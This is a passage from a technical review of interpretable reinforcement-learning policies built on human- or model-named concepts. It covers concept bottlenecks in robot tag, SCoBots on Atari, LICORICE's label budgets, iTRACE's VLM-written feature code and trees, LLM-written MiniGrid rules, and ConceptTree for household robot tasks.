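| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 32% |
| Physical robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Physical robots, concepts corrected at every step | – | 95% | 0% |

The strict version beat the network without concepts, even though a bottleneck can only remove information. This is probably because training on the concept labels helped the early layers extract the right information from the observations, which training on the reward alone did not achieve here. The network without concepts had learned to drive in circles while tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did. The result therefore shows that labels can help a network that otherwise trains badly, but not that a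 concept policy would beat a well-trained network. The win rates also come from only two training runs per model.

Leaving out certain concepts greatly lowered the win rate. In the game with two robots per team, a strict bottleneck won only 23 percent of the time without the angles and distances. With only the angles and distances, it won 80 percent of the time, nearly as often as with the full list. The concepts that sound most like an explanation, such as "the attackers are coming from the left", added very little to the win rate.

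The policy with all the concepts did much worse on physical robots, which move differently from the simulated ones. The mean squared error for the angle to an opponent rose from 0.10 in simulation to 3.48 on the robots, which corresponds to typical errors of 18 and 107 degrees. When Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the correct values at every step, the win rate rose from 25 to 95 percent. A motion-capture system was already measuring the robots' positions, so simple geometry could have supplied the angles and distances without a learned predictor. Engineers should probably compute concepts like these directly when they can write the function to do so.

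Correcting only some of the concepts gave mixed results. The robots won 80 percent of their matches when the angles and distances were corrected. They won 60 percent when the range and target were also corrected but the strategy was not. Each policy played only 20 physical matches, so this difference could be due to chance.

#### Finding out what a team relies on

Grupen used the bottleneck to study how agents work together in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. According to Grupen, the concept policies performed about as well as policies without concepts. The main experiments overwrote a concept with an uninformative value, such as zero, and measured how much reward the team lost. Unlike the corrections in the tag game, these edits were meant to worsen performance.

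In a cooking game, two agents have to bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup. Grupen overwrote everything an agent's concepts recorded about its teammate. The reward fell sharply for some pairs but did not change for others, because those agents were working independently on opposite sides of the kitchen. Grupen also overwrote what an agent's concepts recorded about itself. For some agents, the team did just as well without this information, which showed that those agents contributed nothing.

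Among the pairs that cooperated, the only teammate concept that mattered was the direction the teammate was facing. To check that the agents weren't just reacting to a strange input, Grupen also substituted directions they had encountered before. New agents trained without this concept came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen considers this reliance on a single signal a sign of brittleness and one reason such agents often fail with unfamiliar partners. A policy given a long list of sensible concepts may therefore use only one or two of them.

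In another game, agents harvest fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a river. By comparing the effects of overwriting different concepts, Grupen found that one agent was watching another clean the river and moving in to eat the fruit that appeared. Without the concepts for the pollution or for the cleaner's direction, the watching agent lost its way and collided with a third agent. Both lost reward, which had at first looked like a sign that they were cooperating.

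These experiments depend on knowing what each concept stands for. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses no concept labels, so people have to work out afterwards what its concepts mean.

### Relations from fixed functions, and a tree at the end

The agents of Delfosse and colleagues, called successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots), are the only ones in this group that end with a decision tree. They are built in five steps:

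1. **Extract the objects.** For each object on the screen, the agent receives properties such as its type and its current and previous position.
2. **Compute the relations.** Fixed functions turn these properties into relational concepts, such as the point where one object will cross another's path.
3. **Prune.** A person deletes objects, properties, relations and actions that seem irrelevant to the game. This step is optional.
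4. **Train.** A small neural network learns to play from the remaining concepts with PPO.
5. **Distill.** VIPER turns the network into a tree.

In one Skiing situation, for example, the tree turns the skier right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

The relations are especially useful to a tree. If one concept is "ball position minus paddle position", a single test shows which side of the paddle the ball is on. A tree given only the two positions has to approximate this comparison with many tests, such as whether the ball is below 40 while the paddle is above 40, then the same at 50, and so on. A network can compute the difference internally. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games, while the networks were noticeably affected in only one.

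#### Scores in nine Atari games

The table compares SCoBots with deep agents, which are neural networks that play from the screen image. All agents trained with PPO for 20 million frames, and each score is an average over three training runs.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot, no human guidance | SCoBot, guided by a person | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
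| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game. This is roughly true of the unguided SCoBots, but the deep agents were not very strong. In the version of the games used here, each step has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action. In an older version without these repeats, and with clipped rewards during training, deep agents scored about 10,400 points in Asterix and about 13,300 in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues report no SCoBot scores for that version, so it is unclear whether SCoBots would have matched those scores.

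When a person removed concepts, the agent's score could rise or fall. In Seaquest, the person removed all the relations, and the score more than doubled. In Boxing, the person removed the previous positions and the speeds, which left the agent with no direct information about movement, and its score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. In Pong, pruning repaired a hidden defect in the policy. No two games ended up with the same list of concepts, which suggests how much of this work must be redone for each new task.

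The gains in Skiing and Kangaroo have a different source, the extra rewards that the guided agents received in those games. Skiing gives the reward for passing between the flags only at the end of a run, so an agent has trouble learning which moves earned it. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's distance to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between two flags, so they also added a reward for speed. Named concepts made these rewards easy to write, but the deep agents did not receive these rewards, so the higher scores are weak evidence about the value of concepts as inputs.

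The object list came from the game's memory and had almost no errors. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5 percent of the objects and shifted the positions by random amounts, typically about three pixels. The agents learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo. But this test used networks instead of trees. Trees may be more sensitive to such errors, because a shift of three pixels can push a value across a threshold.

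### Learning concepts from a few hundred labels

Most concepts in images can't be computed with a simple formula, so a predictor has to learn them from labels. In LICORICE, Ye and colleagues tried to find out how few labels are enough. Because early labels don't cover the situations that the agent reaches later, LICORICE divides the label budget over several rounds:

1. **Collect images.** The agent acts with its current policy and keeps each image with a small probability, such as 2 or 10 percent. Consecutive images are nearly identical, while the kept ones are further apart in time and so less alike. This is the step that decorrelates the data. The agent stops when it has several times as many images as it may label in this round.
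2. **Choose images to label.** Five concept predictors train separately on the labels collected so far. The program asks for labels for the images on which they disagree most, retrains the predictors, and repeats this until the round's budget is gone.
3. **Train the concept predictor.** The predictor that the policy actually uses trains on all the labels from this and earlier rounds.
4. **Train the policy.** The program freezes the concept predictor and trains the rest of the policy with PPO. The improved policy then collects the images for the next round.

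For a concept with categories, the disagreement is 1 minus the share of votes for the most popular answer. It is 0 if all five predictors output "door open" and 0.4 if three output "open" and two output "closed", so an image with the second result is more likely to get a label. For a numerical concept, the disagreement is the variance of the five predictions.

In the image-based version of cart-pole, the budget is 500 labeled images over four rounds, or 125 per round. In each round, the agent acts for roughly 62,500 steps and keeps about one image in 50, which gives 1,250 candidates. The 125 images most worth labeling are chosen from these.

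#### Results with a limited budget

Ye and colleagues used five image-based environments. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach its goal, and in DynamicObstacles it has to avoid moving balls. The comparison with full labeling uses the joint training method of Zabounidis and colleagues, which needs a label at every step. The other comparison is with the best of three simpler ways to use the same labeling budget: labeling the first images the agent sees, labeling random images during training, or choosing images by disagreement but only at the start. Rewards are percentages of the reward earned by a policy that receives the true concept values.

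| Environment (number of concepts) | Labeled images | LICORICE | Best simple method | Full labeling (labeled images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images (4) | 500 | 100% | 36% | 100% (4 million) |
| DoorKey (12) | 300 | 99% | 89% | 100% (4 million) |
| DynamicObstacles (11) | 300 | 99% | 99% | 97% (1 million) |
| Boxing (8) | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 100% (15 million) |
| Pong (7) | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% (10 million) |

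LICORICE matched full labeling with between 1/2,000 and about 1/13,000 of the labels. But the fully labeled policy that sets the 100 percent mark is also built on concepts, so the table doesn't show whether using concepts lowers reward compared with an ordinary network that plays from images.

How much each part of the method matters depends on the task. With a single round, the reward in cart-pole fell to 53 percent, which would be expected if a better policy reaches states that the early labels didn't cover. Without the step that spreads the images out in time, the reward in DoorKey fell to 78 percent. Without the choice by disagreement, the reward in DynamicObstacles fell to 58 percent, but it varied greatly across the five training runs. The concept error there was 0.00 with or without this step, so wrong concept values may not explain the drop.

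A high reward in Pong doesn't show that a person can trust the concept values. With 1,000 labeled images, the policy earned 99 percent of the reward even though 65 percent of the concept values were wrong. With 5,000 images, 24 percent were still wrong. Many of these errors may be small, because a value counts as wrong even if it is off by a single step, and some of the concepts have hundreds of possible values. The policy also trains on the predicted values, so it can learn to compensate for consistent errors.

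Ye and colleagues also added artificial errors to the concept values and tested the effect of correcting them. The reward rose as they corrected more concepts. In two examples from DoorKey, correcting the concept for whether the door was open was enough to change the agent's action.

### The price of human concepts

A budget of 500 labels requires more than 500 values, because each labeled image needs a value for every concept. The 300 images for DoorKey require 3,600 values, and the 5,000 images for Pong require 35,000. If a person needed five seconds per value, this would take 5 hours for DoorKey and 49 hours for Pong. Full labeling of Pong would take about 11 years without a break, whereas a small team could label the images that LICORICE uses.

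These hours are hypothetical, because Ye and colleagues took the labels from the games' source code or memory instead of having people label images by hand. A person would make more mistakes, and the weaker results with a VLM as the labeler suggest that mistakes hurt performance. Most people would be unable to judge some of the values, such as the paddle's jerk in Pong. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the labeler would have to judge it from four consecutive images.

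The budgets also leave out the labels needed to find the right settings. Ye and colleagues raised the budget for each environment until the agent reached 99 percent of the reward and, for Pong, until the concept error was also acceptable. They chose the number of rounds by comparing reward and concept error across several options. Measuring concept error takes true labels beyond the budget, so a designer with exactly 500 labels would have to guess the settings.

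None of these studies measured how much work it takes to list the concepts, and selection algorithms such as DRS also need someone to supply the list. The researchers chose concepts for games they already understood well. The choice of concepts can matter a lot. In the tag experiment, leaving out the angles and distances lowered performance by 60 percentage points.

In most of these policies, people can also read only the concepts, not how the policy chooses actions from them. Zabounidis and colleagues, Grupen, and Ye and colleagues all put a neural network after the concepts. In LICORICE, this network has two layers of 64 nodes. SCoBots end in a decision tree, but they get their objects from the game's memory. None of the experiments trained a tree on concepts that a predictor had learned from a few hundred labeled images. Such a tree might need more labels than the networks did, because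 an error in a concept's value near a threshold can send the tree down a different branch.

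## Experiments in which a model names the concepts and writes code to measure them

LICORICE reduced the number of labels a concept predictor needs, but people still chose the concepts, and the policy that used them was a neural network. iTRACE, the system in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, uses large pre-trained models to choose and measure the concepts, and its final policy is a decision tree. In the first version of the paper, the researchers called the system SILVA and tested it on a partly different set of tasks.

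### From a task description to a tree

iTRACE builds a policy in four steps:

1. **Name the concepts.** A VLM, ChatGPT-4o, receives a written description of the task and some sample images. It lists the features that matter for the next action and marks those that require more than one image, such as speed.
2. **Write the code.** A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a program that computes these features from an image or a pair of images.
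3. **Replace the code with a network.** An exploration policy collects images, and the program computes the feature values for each one. A small neural network learns to predict these values directly from the image.
4. **Train the tree.** An interpretable control tree, in the version for discrete actions, learns to choose actions from the network's output with PPO.

The program in step 2 works on an image that Segment Anything, another pre-trained model, has divided into regions. Segment Anything doesn't identify what the regions show, so a VLM labels them in a few example images. The code-writing model looks in these examples for traits, such as area, color, shape or position, that distinguish each type of object. New images come without labels, so the finished program has to find the objects by those traits.

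In an invented example for the Atari game Skiing, the image is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The program finds two regions that look like the poles of a gate, 40 and 72 pixels from the left edge and both 120 pixels from the top. It divides these distances by the image's width or height, so it outputs 0.25 and 0.45 for the poles and 0.57 for the gate's vertical position. The skier is 80 pixels from the left edge, or 0.50, and was at 0.48 in the previous image, so the horizontal speed is 0.02 per image. The skier is to the right of the gate and moving further away from it.

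Even a simple concept like "next gate" requires deciding what to measure. If the program always picked the gate closest to the skier, it would sometimes pick one the skier had just passed. The tree would then steer toward the wrong gate, and someone reading the tree would see only that it was steering toward the "next gate".

The final list for Skiing contains positions and a speed, but none of the relations between objects that helped the SCoBots trees, such as the skier's distance from the gate. Only the formulas at the leaves can compare two positions, which may make the task harder for the tree than necessary.

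### How iTRACE filters out bad answers

VLMs can be poor at locating objects. When the researchers drew a grid over an image and asked ChatGPT-4o to describe it tile by tile, it placed two trees in the wrong squares. According to the researchers, VLMs typically cut an image into patches of, for example, 32 by 32 pixels, and can confuse the positions of objects within the same patch. One image can't show how common such errors are, but they are why iTRACE takes positions from the segmented regions instead of asking the VLM.

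The first version of the system used a handwritten function that groups neighboring pixels of exactly the same color. That works for the flat colors of an old video game but would fail on a photograph. Segment Anything makes the method more widely applicable, but the researchers acknowledge that iTRACE still depends on good segmentation.

#### Voting on the concepts

To avoid relying on a single answer, the researchers asked for the list of concepts 50 times and kept the most frequent list. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the winning list in 44 of 50 answers for Lunar Lander and 24 for Boxing, but only 7 for Skiing.

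Lists that differed only slightly counted as different answers, so the low number for Skiing doesn't mean that the other 43 lists were bad. For example, the third most frequent list had the same five entries as the winning list, plus the skier's direction.

A list can also win the vote easily and still leave out something useful. The winning list for Lunar Lander includes the lander's position, speed and angle, but not whether its legs are touching the ground. One of the control trees that Paleja and colleagues trained for this task tests for leg contact. The vote is better at removing obviously useless answers, such as the two refusals to help among the 50 replies for Lunar Lander.

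#### Voting on the code

The researchers also queried the model 50 times for the code. They ran each program on 100 random images and rejected it if it failed to run or gave constant or repetitive values. They then grouped programs with identical outputs and chose the largest group.

These groups were often small. In the first version, between 14 and 38 percent of the single-image programs agreed, depending on the task. In the later version, the share was 72 percent in Skiing but only 4 percent in both BabyAI (the grid world with the red ball) and Highway (a driving simulator). If these percentages refer to all 50 queries, the winning groups in BabyAI and Highway each had only two programs.

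Agreement is low partly because the criterion is strict. One program may return the center of a region and another the center of the box around it. Both may be reasonable, but their outputs differ in the decimals, so they end up in different groups.

High agreement doesn't prove that a program is correct. All 50 programs came from the same model and the same prompt, and the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to 0. If one program measures the wrong gate as the "next gate", most of the others may repeat the mistake, and it can win the vote. The other checks won't catch it, since a program that measures the wrong gate still runs without errors and produces varied numbers.

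### The network that imitates the code

The chosen program is far too slow for reinforcement learning, mainly because it has to segment every image. Processing 32 images took 76 seconds with the program and 0.004 seconds with the network that replaces it. At these speeds, a million images would take the program about four weeks and the network about two minutes.

For each environment, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. They measured mean squared error for numerical features and accuracy for yes-or-no features.

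| Environment | Mean squared error, numerical features | Accuracy, yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 0.00023, 0.00025, 0.0020, 0.0039, 0.0024, 0.00034 | – |
| BabyAI | 0.0001, 0.0001 | 100%, 97.9%, 97.5%, 97.2% |
| Highway | 0.0000, 0.0000, 1.153, 0.0268, 0.0209 | 98.8%, 94.8% |

The Highway figures 0.948 and 1.153 appear side by side in the original table and are easy to misread. The first is most likely an accuracy and the second an error, because the researchers mention only one numerical feature with a notably high error.

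The square root of a mean squared error gives a typical error in the feature's own units. For the skier's position, this is 1.8 percent of the image width, or about 3 pixels. For the least accurate feature in Skiing, it is about 6 percent of the image. The skier's speed isn't in the table because it is the difference between two positions, so errors in both positions affect it. For the worst feature in Highway, the typical error is about 1.07, which would be larger than the whole image if that feature were a position expressed as a share of the image.

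All these figures compare the network with the program that a model wrote, not with the true state of the game. If the program mistakes a red box for the red ball, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The 100 percent for "ball visible" in BabyAI therefore shows only that the network reproduces the program's answers.

The researchers could have checked this, at least in part, because BabyAI and Highway both supply feature vectors that describe the full state. The true position of the ball was therefore available for comparison.

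Unlike LICORICE, iTRACE doesn't collect new images as the policy improves, so the network may be less accurate on parts of the slope that only a skilled skier reaches.

### How well the trees performed

The researchers compared the trained tree with several other policies in Skiing, BabyAI and Highway:

- a neural network that learns directly from the images,
- a neural network that receives the same concepts as the tree,
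- the same kind of tree with random parameters and no training,
- two sets of if-else rules, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which use the same concepts,
- a policy that acts at random.

In all three environments, the trained tree performed almost as well as the network that learns from images, which the researchers treat as the upper limit. The tree receives only a handful of concept values from the images, so those values must contain most of the information these tasks require. The first version of the paper also covers cart-pole, where the method fell short, possibly because two of the four concepts are speeds, which the program has to compute from small changes between images.

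The tree also did better than the network that receives the same concepts. This is surprising, because a large enough network can closely approximate any such tree. The most likely explanation is that the network trained badly with the chosen settings, as some networks did in Paleja and colleagues' driving experiments. The result is good evidence that the tree can learn from these concepts, but weak evidence that trees are better than networks.

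From the if-else rules, the researchers concluded that VLMs can't produce valid policies by themselves. A VLM can name sensible concepts and still get the thresholds wrong, such as how many pixels before a gate the skier has to start turning. Reinforcement learning finds these thresholds by trial and error.

None of the comparisons used concepts that people had chosen, so the experiments can't support the claim in the paper's introduction that VLMs match human performance at defining and extracting features. The researchers also ran each trained policy five times with different random seeds, which measures how much the results vary between games but not how much they would vary if the tree were retrained. That variation might be considerable, because the tree's nodes used Gumbel-Softmax, the noisy training method that did poorly in Paleja and colleagues' tests.

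The researchers didn't test whether people can understand the trees. Instead, they cite an earlier study with people by Paleja and colleagues, who used similar trees but not concepts named by a VLM.

### What people still had to do

The researchers say iTRACE works without human annotation and without a human in the loop. No person labeled any images, but the claim that no human was in the loop is too strong, because people wrote the task descriptions, which contain many of the concepts the VLM later listed.

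| Content of the human-written description | Concept on the final list |
|---|---|
| Skiing: pass between both poles of a gate | horizontal positions of the two poles |
| Skiing: only gates and trees below the skier matter | height of the next gate, position of the nearest tree |
| Skiing: a noticeable drop in speed is a sign of too much sideways movement | horizontal speed |
| BabyAI: the red ball may or may not be in view | ball visible |
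| BabyAI: do not move onto or turn toward an occupied square | blocked ahead, blocked left, blocked right |

The VLM still had to turn these sentences into a short list of measurable quantities and leave out irrelevant details. But the experiment doesn't show that it could have found the concepts from the images alone. In the first version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that some readers may see the description as an unfair advantage, but point out that a person can learn a game by playing it, while the VLM in their setup can't.

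The instructions also include advice on measurement. The Highway description includes an instruction to calculate lane width from the distance between lane markers, not from the segmented regions. The general instructions for writing code prohibit merging regions and dividing the image into fixed horizontal bands. Such specific rules were probably added after earlier failures. The general rules only need to be written once, but the advice about lanes would not help in another task.

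The researchers also changed the program for pairs of images by hand, because it was written to call the slow single-image program and they wanted it to use the fast network instead. In Skiing, this code only subtracts one position from another, and they kept its logic the same. The change was small, but it means the pipeline didn't run from start to finish on its own.

The claim that iTRACE works in unseen environments applies to its procedure. Each environment gets its own concepts, program, network and tree, so a tree for Skiing is of no use in Highway. The researchers chose these three environments partly so that the VLM would have to reason about the task instead of recalling an answer from its training data. However, all three are public and existed before the models were trained, so the models may well have encountered descriptions of them.

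### Concepts from game manuals

Concepts can also come from a game's instruction manual, which usually exists already. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used the manuals of Atari games to decide which features an agent should receive. According to *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability*, the system then detected objects in the game without human labels and matched them to those in the manual.

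Even with a manual that lists trees as obstacles for the skier, the system still has to identify which green shape on the screen is a tree. Wu and colleagues reported that the resulting features could be noisy and inconsistent. iTRACE gives the VLM the description and the images together, and the code refers to segmented regions, which should make it easier to match words to objects. These experiments didn't compare the two systems on the same games, so it is unclear how much of the noise iTRACE's approach removes.

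The first version of the iTRACE paper suggests that manuals could replace the task descriptions. This would save the work of writing a description, though in a manual a person also explains what matters in the game.

### Rules written by a newer model

The two models in iTRACE date from 2024. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, used a much newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write both the concepts and the rules that choose an action. They worked with MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The agent sees a window of 7 by 7 squares, and the simulator supplies a code for the object in each square, so the model didn't have to recognize anything in an image.

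Each concept is a short function, so a reader can verify what it means by reading a few lines of code. "Key ahead" checks whether the square in front of the agent contains the code for a key. "Key visible" checks for that code in every square in the window except the agent's own.

In the task Unlock, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. Kadkol and Wong print a condensed version of the model's policy, which goes through these rules in order and uses the first one that applies:

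1. If there is an open door ahead, move forward.
2. If there is a locked or closed door ahead, try to open it.
3. If there is a key ahead, pick it up.
4. If a key is visible, go toward it.
5. If a door is visible, go toward it.
6. Otherwise, turn right at a wall, move forward if the square ahead is empty, and turn left at anything else.

The rules have a flaw similar to the one in the invented robot's tree. None of them checks whether the agent is carrying the key. Suppose the agent starts with the door in view and the key behind it. Rule 5 takes it to the door, and rule 2 makes it try to open the door. The door stays locked and nothing in the agent's view changes, so it keeps trying forever.

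According to a comment next to rule 5, the agent already has the key at this point, but the rule doesn't check this. A person who reads only the comments would miss the problem. The full policy may include such a check, but in the condensed version a reader can see the flaw without running the agent.

#### The human part of the work

The model needed some human help, although Kadkol and Wong describe their demonstrations as having "effectively no human cost". It received a description of the task and, in some cases, a strategy in words. Kadkol and Wong then ran each policy, looked at what the agent did, and explained any failure to the model so that it could try again. The number of corrections ranged from none for the simplest task, walking to a goal in an empty room, to about six for the longest, in which the agent also has to clear a blocked door and fetch a box.

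Having a person watch the agent can reveal errors that voting can't. If the agent pushes against a locked door, the person can see that the policy is wrong, even if 50 copies of the program give the same answer. But the person has to know what the agent should be doing.

Some policies had access to the full state of the grid instead of the agent's limited view. For these, people also supplied functions such as "go to the key". The model wrote an optimal policy with eight rules for UnlockPickup, a task in which the agent has to unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. One rule sends the agent to the door if it has the key and the door isn't open. The rules are short because the function "go to" finds the path.

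Kadkol and Wong then replaced individual rules in this policy with random actions. The return was still about 0.88 when the agent picked up the key or opened the door at random, since an agent that is already next to the key will soon pick it up by chance. It was about 0.56 when the agent moved at random instead of going to the door, and only about 0.2 when it searched for the box at random. In this task, a mistake in a rule for finding an object therefore lowers the return much more than a mistake in a rule for using it.

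#### Why the final policy was a neural network

Kadkol and Wong used the readable rules to train a DQN, not as the final policy. In their first method, the DQN starts by learning from successful runs of the rules, then follows the rules some of the time while it explores.

With damaged rules, the network trained by this method began by copying the rules, including the random actions, and its return then fell to nearly zero before it recovered. The second method teaches the network how promising each situation is but gives it no initial preference for any action. With it, the network reached a return of about 0.9 within half a million steps for most policies with one damaged rule. Even with the random box search, it eventually reached a similar level, while the rules alone reached 0.2. A network without any help stayed near zero.

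These results show that imperfect rules can be very useful for training, but not that a policy has to give up readability to benefit from them. A control tree could also start from a model's rules and then adjust its thresholds with PPO, but Kadkol and Wong didn't try this.

### Whether readable rules are easy to repair

*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) describes another policy made of explicit rules. Its inputs are predicates, which are true-or-false statements about, for example, whether an object is visible, how two objects are arranged or what the agent remembers. Each rule has a weight and links a combination of predicates to an action. According to the paper, a failure can be traced to a missing predicate, an overly broad condition, a wrong action or a bad weight.

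The flaw in the Unlock rules fits this description well. Rules 2 and 5 lack the predicate "carrying the key", and adding it would prevent the agent from getting stuck at the door. The system in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models* also includes a model that predicts what an action will change. A designer could use such a model to check what happens if the agent tries to open a locked door without a key, and find the problem before the agent encounters it.

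Kadkol and Wong had less encouraging results. Some of the policies that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote for the limited view made the agent walk in circles or alternate between the same few actions. The causes were hard to isolate because such behavior results from many rules acting together. A person can easily read each rule and still not foresee what a few dozen of them will do over a hundred steps. Kadkol and Wong therefore created their own failures by damaging one or two rules at a time.

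The importance of "carrying the key" also depended on the task. Kadkol and Wong wrote three sets of rules by hand to imitate the range of quality they had seen from the model. The worst set used only the square ahead, not what the agent was carrying. In Unlock, networks trained with any of the three sets reached similar returns within a million steps. In UnlockPickup, where the order of actions matters more, the network trained with the worst set stayed at a return of about 0.1, while the others started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

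### What newer models may change

The conclusion that VLMs can't write valid policies now looks outdated, at least for simple symbolic tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote an optimal policy for UnlockPickup, although it had ready-made functions for moving around. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Kadkol and Wong also corrected the model's failed attempts and gave their agent exact object codes. For a game like Skiing, the model would still have to choose thresholds for continuous positions and speeds, and training by trial and error helps most with that choice.

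Newer models probably also write code that fails less often and may be better at locating objects in images. If so, iTRACE might need fewer queries and no longer depend on a separate segmentation model. Neither paper tests this, since Kadkol and Wong worked without images.

Better code would still need to be checked against the true state, because a program can run on every image and measure a slightly different quantity from the one in its name. That error is harder to notice than a crash in a program from 2024. The check takes little work in a simulator, where a designer can run the program on a few thousand images, compare each result with the simulator's value, and look at the images where they disagree. For a robot in the real world, someone would have to measure the true values first.

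## Experiments in which a model labels the concepts, or features are learned without names

A program that detects whether a cup contains coffee is much harder to write than one that measures a skier's position. Wen and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model (VLM) label concepts like this in the training images for ConceptTree, their system for a robot arm that does household tasks.

### From yes-or-no questions to a tree

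ConceptTree takes four steps:

1. **Propose the concepts.** A language model receives the task description, the list of the robot's skills and the order in which an expert uses them. It proposes yes-or-no concepts of a few permitted types, such as whether a door is open or whether one object is inside another. People then delete candidates that are ambiguous, redundant, irrelevant or not visible to the camera. Between 11 and 21 concepts remain for each task.
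2. **Label the images.** A VLM, GPT-5.1, answers each question about an image with 1 or 0. Its instructions are to answer 0 when in doubt.
3. **Train the concept predictor.** A ready-made image network turns each image into 512 numbers. A layer of weighted sums, the projection, turns these into one score z per concept. The concept value is 1 / (1 + exp(−(pz + q))), where training sets p and q separately for each concept.
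4. **Fit the tree.** A standard algorithm fits a tree that predicts the expert's skill from the concept values of the current and the previous step. No path may contain more than seven tests.

The robot runs only the image network, the projection, the tree and the controllers that carry out skills such as "open the microwave".

The training data came from five runs of each task, with 50 camera images from the start of every skill. The VLM labeled only the first image, and the researchers copied its labels to the other 49, which cover the next five seconds. Some of the copied labels are therefore wrong. For example, a door may already be opening while its label is still "closed". These errors probably do little harm, since the robot chooses a skill before it starts moving, when the scene looks like the first image.

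This left only 180 images to label across all four tasks, which required about 2,900 answers. At the five seconds per answer assumed earlier for human labeling, one person could have labeled them all in about four hours. The VLM saved little work here, though it would save far more in a task that needs thousands of labeled images.

Matching the VLM's answers is not the predictor's only objective. Its training minimizes

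L_concept + λL_skill,

where L_concept measures the disagreement with the VLM and L_skill measures how badly a linear rule predicts the expert's skill from the concept values. The second term keeps information that the robot needs for its decisions. It can also pull a value away from what its name means, a form of the leakage that the next section examines.

### Results on four robot tasks

In Fruits-Snacks, the robot puts fruit in a fridge and snacks in a cabinet. In Heat-Bread, it warms bread in a microwave and puts it on a plate. In Cola, it pours a drink over ice and tidies up. In Coffee, it brews coffee by hand with a funnel and kettles. The expert sequences for these tasks have 9, 7, 9 and 11 skills, respectively.

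The completion rate is the share of this sequence that a policy gets right before its first wrong choice. A policy that makes its first mistake at step 5 of Coffee scores 4/11, or 36 percent. The table gives average completion rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs. All policies except the one in the last row also use information from the previous step.

| Policy | Fruits-Snacks | Heat-Bread | Cola | Coffee |
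|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptTree | 94.9 ± 6.2 | 84.6 ± 4.6 | 95.1 ± 4.5 | 37.1 ± 17.4 |
| Sparse linear rule on the same concepts | 100 ± 0 | 79.7 ± 3.9 | 87.3 ± 2.2 | 18.2 ± 6.1 |
| VLM that picks the skill directly | 43.1 ± 2.8 | 68.0 ± 2.4 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 5.5 ± 2.2 |
| Sparse linear rule on concepts trained with CLIP | 34.4 ± 9.3 | 11.7 ± 3.6 | 35.8 ± 4.1 | 13.5 ± 3.0 |
| ConceptTree without the previous step | 95.6 ± 2.5 | 35.7 ± 7.0 | 78.4 ± 5.6 | 22.6 ± 14.5 |

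The linear rule gives each skill a weighted sum of the concept values and picks the skill with the highest sum. The tree did better in three tasks and worse in one. Its largest lead, 19 points in Coffee, is hardly bigger than the spread between the tree's training runs, and Coffee had only five test episodes. The results are good evidence that the tree performs little or no worse than a linear rule, and weaker evidence that it performs better.

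The tree's decisions also have shorter explanations. The average path ranges from 3.2 tests in Fruits-Snacks to 5.8 in Coffee, while the linear rule, although called sparse, combines 16 to 19 weights for each skill. But the full Coffee tree contains about 55 tests, so a person can follow one decision but would struggle to understand the whole policy.

Heat-Bread shows why concept values from the previous step matter. After the robot closes the microwave with the bread inside, it has to press the switch, which is step four, and then open the door again. The microwave is closed both times, so the current concepts can't distinguish the two situations. The previous values can, because the door was open one step earlier in the first case and closed in the second. Without the previous values, ConceptTree completed 35.7 percent of the sequence, or two and a half steps.

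#### What the completion rate leaves out

The comparison with the VLM favors ConceptTree, which learned from five demonstrations of the exact sequence, while the VLM worked from a task description. In Fruits-Snacks, the expert always moves the mango first, then the lemon, then the orange. Unless its instructions specify this order, a VLM that starts with the lemon makes a sensible choice but gets no credit for anything after it. Ambiguity about the order can't explain every failure, however. In Coffee, the VLM averaged 0.6 correct steps, so it chose the wrong first skill in at least 40 percent of episodes.

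The completion rate also doesn't measure how often the robot would succeed on its own, because when a policy chose wrongly, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot perform the correct skill. The robot therefore never had to recover from a mistake such as pouring coffee powder before the funnel was in place. The controllers can also fail. Each succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, but at exactly 90 percent, a chain of 11 skills would succeed only 31 percent of the time.

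Since every task has one fixed sequence, a program that counted steps without using the camera would score 100 percent. ConceptTree doesn't receive a step count, so it must infer its progress through the task from the images. The experiments test that ability under changes in lighting, object locations and irrelevant objects, but not whether the robot would adapt if someone had already completed a step, such as putting the lemon in the fridge.

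### Which parts of ConceptTree matter

Wen and colleagues replaced the VLM's answers with scores from CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. Completion rates dropped substantially in all four tasks, and the trees became much larger. This is probably because an image can match a phrase well even when the concept doesn't apply. For example, a photo of a closed fridge has a lot in common with the phrase "fridge door open".

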